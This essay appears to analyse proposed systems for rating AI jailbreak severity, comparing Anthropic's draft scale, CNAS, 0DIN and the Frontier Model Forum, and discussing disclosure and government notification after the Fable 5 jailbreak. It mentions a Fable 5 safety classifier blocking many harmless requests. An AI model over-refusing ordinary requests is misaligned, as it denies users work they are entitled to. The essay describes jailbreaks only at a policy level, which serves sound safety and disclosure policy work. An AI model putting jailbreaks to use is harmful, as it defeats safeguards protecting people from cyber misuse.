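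Raising a jailbreak's rating after it is published makes sense in one way, because many more people can then use it. But a developer could also use this to argue against disclosure, telling a researcher accurately that publishing a jailbreak would raise its rating from medium to high. A researcher whom the developer has ignored could decide, for the same reason, that publishing is the quickest way to get attention. A confidentiality agreement also keeps the rating down without making the model safer. Developers could publish the discoverability score separately so that readers can see how much of a rating depends on secrecy.

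The definition also gives some jailbreaks two conflicting scores. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero, while one so easy to find that it might as well be public gets the maximum score, and some jailbreaks fit both descriptions. CNAS reports that researchers at Amazon "and several other companies" had jailbroken Fable 5 within days of its launch. If they independently found much the same technique, it was easy to find, and each reporter's silence would have been little protection. Ease of discovery should probably take priority, because the developer can't know who else has found the technique and stayed silent.

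### Weaknesses in the scale

Anthropic wrote the draft, and it benefits if governments treat most jailbreaks as minor. Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the Fable 5 jailbreak was minor at most, though it admitted knowing very little about the details. It also described Anthropic as trying to write the rulebook for the whole industry. Anthropic's partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which gives the draft a broader base, but the conflict of interest remains because most of these companies also develop or sell frontier models and would prefer not to have them recalled.

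A scale drafted by developers could still be good if independent raters got the same results with it. Anthropic could give the details of twenty past jailbreaks to its own staff, CAISI and a few outside security experts, have each group rate them without seeing the others' scores, and publish the differences. If Anthropic's ratings were consistently a level lower, governments would know to adjust for that.

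The draft also covers only cyber misuse, and its axes would need major changes to work for biology. Anthropic gives the highest capability-gain score for help that matters to experts, but much of the fear about biological weapons is that a model will bring a novice closer to expert ability. Breadth also works differently in biology, because a jailbreak that revealed one complete method for making a dangerous pathogen would be narrow but catastrophic.

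The moving baseline is harder to judge. Without it, a government could ban a new model for doing what every older model already does, which is roughly what Anthropic thinks happened in June. But the baseline rises whenever any widely available model becomes more capable or less well protected. If five developers all release models that can help write sophisticated malware, each can truthfully argue that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing to what attackers can get from the other four. All five jailbreaks would then be rated CJS-0, even though attackers could get help from any of the five models.

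FAR.AI reported that a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs $58, so raters assessing Fable 5 need to decide whether a jailbroken Grok counts as an existing tool. Counting it would let one developer's weak safeguards lower the ratings of jailbreaks of other developers' models, but excluding it would leave out something attackers can buy. One solution would be to date every rating and report two scores, one measured against existing tools and the other against a fixed list of dangerous tasks.

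The baseline is also hard for the classifiers to apply. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find and to refuse to find those they can't. But a classifier has to decide whether to block a request before anyone knows what flaws the code contains. This may be one reason Anthropic blocks so many harmless requests.

### Other ways to rate a jailbreak

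Several other systems weigh different things:

| System | What raises the rating | Does it compare the jailbreak with existing tools? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CJS draft, July 2026 | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability | Yes, and no gain means CJS-0 |
| CNAS's proposal, June 2026 | Universality, depth, what the jailbreak unlocks, how far it has spread | Yes, as part of judging what it unlocks |
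| 0DIN's jailbreak score | Companies affected, models affected, range of subjects, quality of the output | Not in the formula |
| Frontier Model Forum, November 2026 | Capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment, ease of discovery | Yes, and capability gain limits the final rating |

CNAS's "depth" adds a useful distinction between a jailbreak that works for a single answer and one that keeps working through a long conversation or agent task. OpenAI's triage of cyber jailbreaks makes a similar distinction. Anthropic's draft covers it only indirectly, through capability gain and breadth.

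0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* takes nearly the opposite approach to Anthropic's. It gives 25% of the weight to the share of companies affected, 15% to the share of models, 30% to the share of subjects on which the technique can work, and 30% to the quality of the output. A jailbreak that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has an average quality of 80% scores:

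10 × (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.667 + 0.30 × 0.8) = 6.95

If the jailbreak affected all five companies and all ten models, 0DIN's score would rise to about 8.4. Under Anthropic's draft, the same spread could lower capability gain, because attackers could get the help elsewhere. 0DIN's score is better for deciding how many developers to warn and Anthropic's for deciding whether to withdraw one model, but neither can be used for both decisions.

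### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* finds the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. Anthropic may have helped write the framework, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm this.

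The Forum scores four components from zero to three, two for severity and two for likelihood, and combines them into a rating from low to critical. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it makes the model about as capable at cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. This criterion is easier to test than the one for Anthropic's top score, because a developer can compare the jailbroken model with a helpful-only one.

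The Forum also treats the two problem cases more carefully. In its framework, capability gain sets a maximum severity as well as a minimum, so publishing a nearly useless jailbreak should not raise its rating to critical. Techniques get a zero for ease of discovery if they require a great deal of money, privileged access or specialised infrastructure. As Tom's Hardware describes it, a reporter's silence isn't enough for a zero, so the technique in Amazon's report would probably score higher even while everyone involved kept it secret.

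Publishing a jailbreak can still raise its score. One that scores two on each of the other components totals six if it is extremely hard to discover, and nine once anyone can look it up. Like Anthropic's, the Forum's baseline changes with the available tools. The Forum warns that a score of zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, and says developers should handle it under their ordinary policies. "Zero" is a better label than "informational", which might lead a busy team to file the report and forget it.

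The framework is also limited to cyber jailbreaks. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum planned to test it on different jailbreaks and invited comments until December 21, 2026. The Forum advised people not to rely on it until then, so it was too early for anyone to have adopted it in earnest. Developers still wrote the new version, although more of them support it than supported Anthropic's draft.

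### Who hears about a jailbreak first

In coordinated disclosure, a flaw is reported to the developer first, but in the Fable 5 case one potential jailbreak reached the government, and officials then described it to Anthropic verbally. The public accounts don't establish whether Amazon had also told Anthropic beforehand. CNAS's statement that Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem suggests that the company knew something about it before the directive arrived, but it may not have had the details needed to reproduce the jailbreak.

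Telling the government early lets it warn banks or power companies that an attack might target, and lets it act if the developer does nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to inform developers and governments at the same time, and they treat even a narrow jailbreak as dangerous in a high-risk field. But officials who hear first may not have the logs, the staff or the other models they need to find out whether a jailbreak gives attackers anything that existing tools don't. In June, officials ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 before Anthropic had finished comparing the jailbreak with existing tools.

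CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process for handling such reports. The two agencies would reproduce the attack and its variants, test it on models from across the industry, rate its severity, inform the rest of the government and authorise public disclosure. The response would depend on the rating, ranging from a patch to identity checks on users to a public shutdown. Testing other companies' models before acting would have answered the central question about Amazon's report. The power to authorise disclosure is more worrying, because a researcher could need permission from the government as well as the developer, and CNAS sets no deadline for either agency.

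Anthropic has since voluntarily promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and notify the appropriate parts of the government. It will also share the safeguards it builds in response, so that the government can test them independently, and send officials its threat reports before publishing them. A new team monitors the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

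The word "significant" in this promise leaves Anthropic a lot of discretion. The company considered Amazon's finding minor, so it might not have notified anyone, and officials could still have heard about it from Amazon first. A safer rule would require the developer to notify the government of any jailbreak that a credible outside team calls serious, and to include its own provisional rating. The government could then dispute the rating and ask for the tests behind it before deciding whether to restrict the model.
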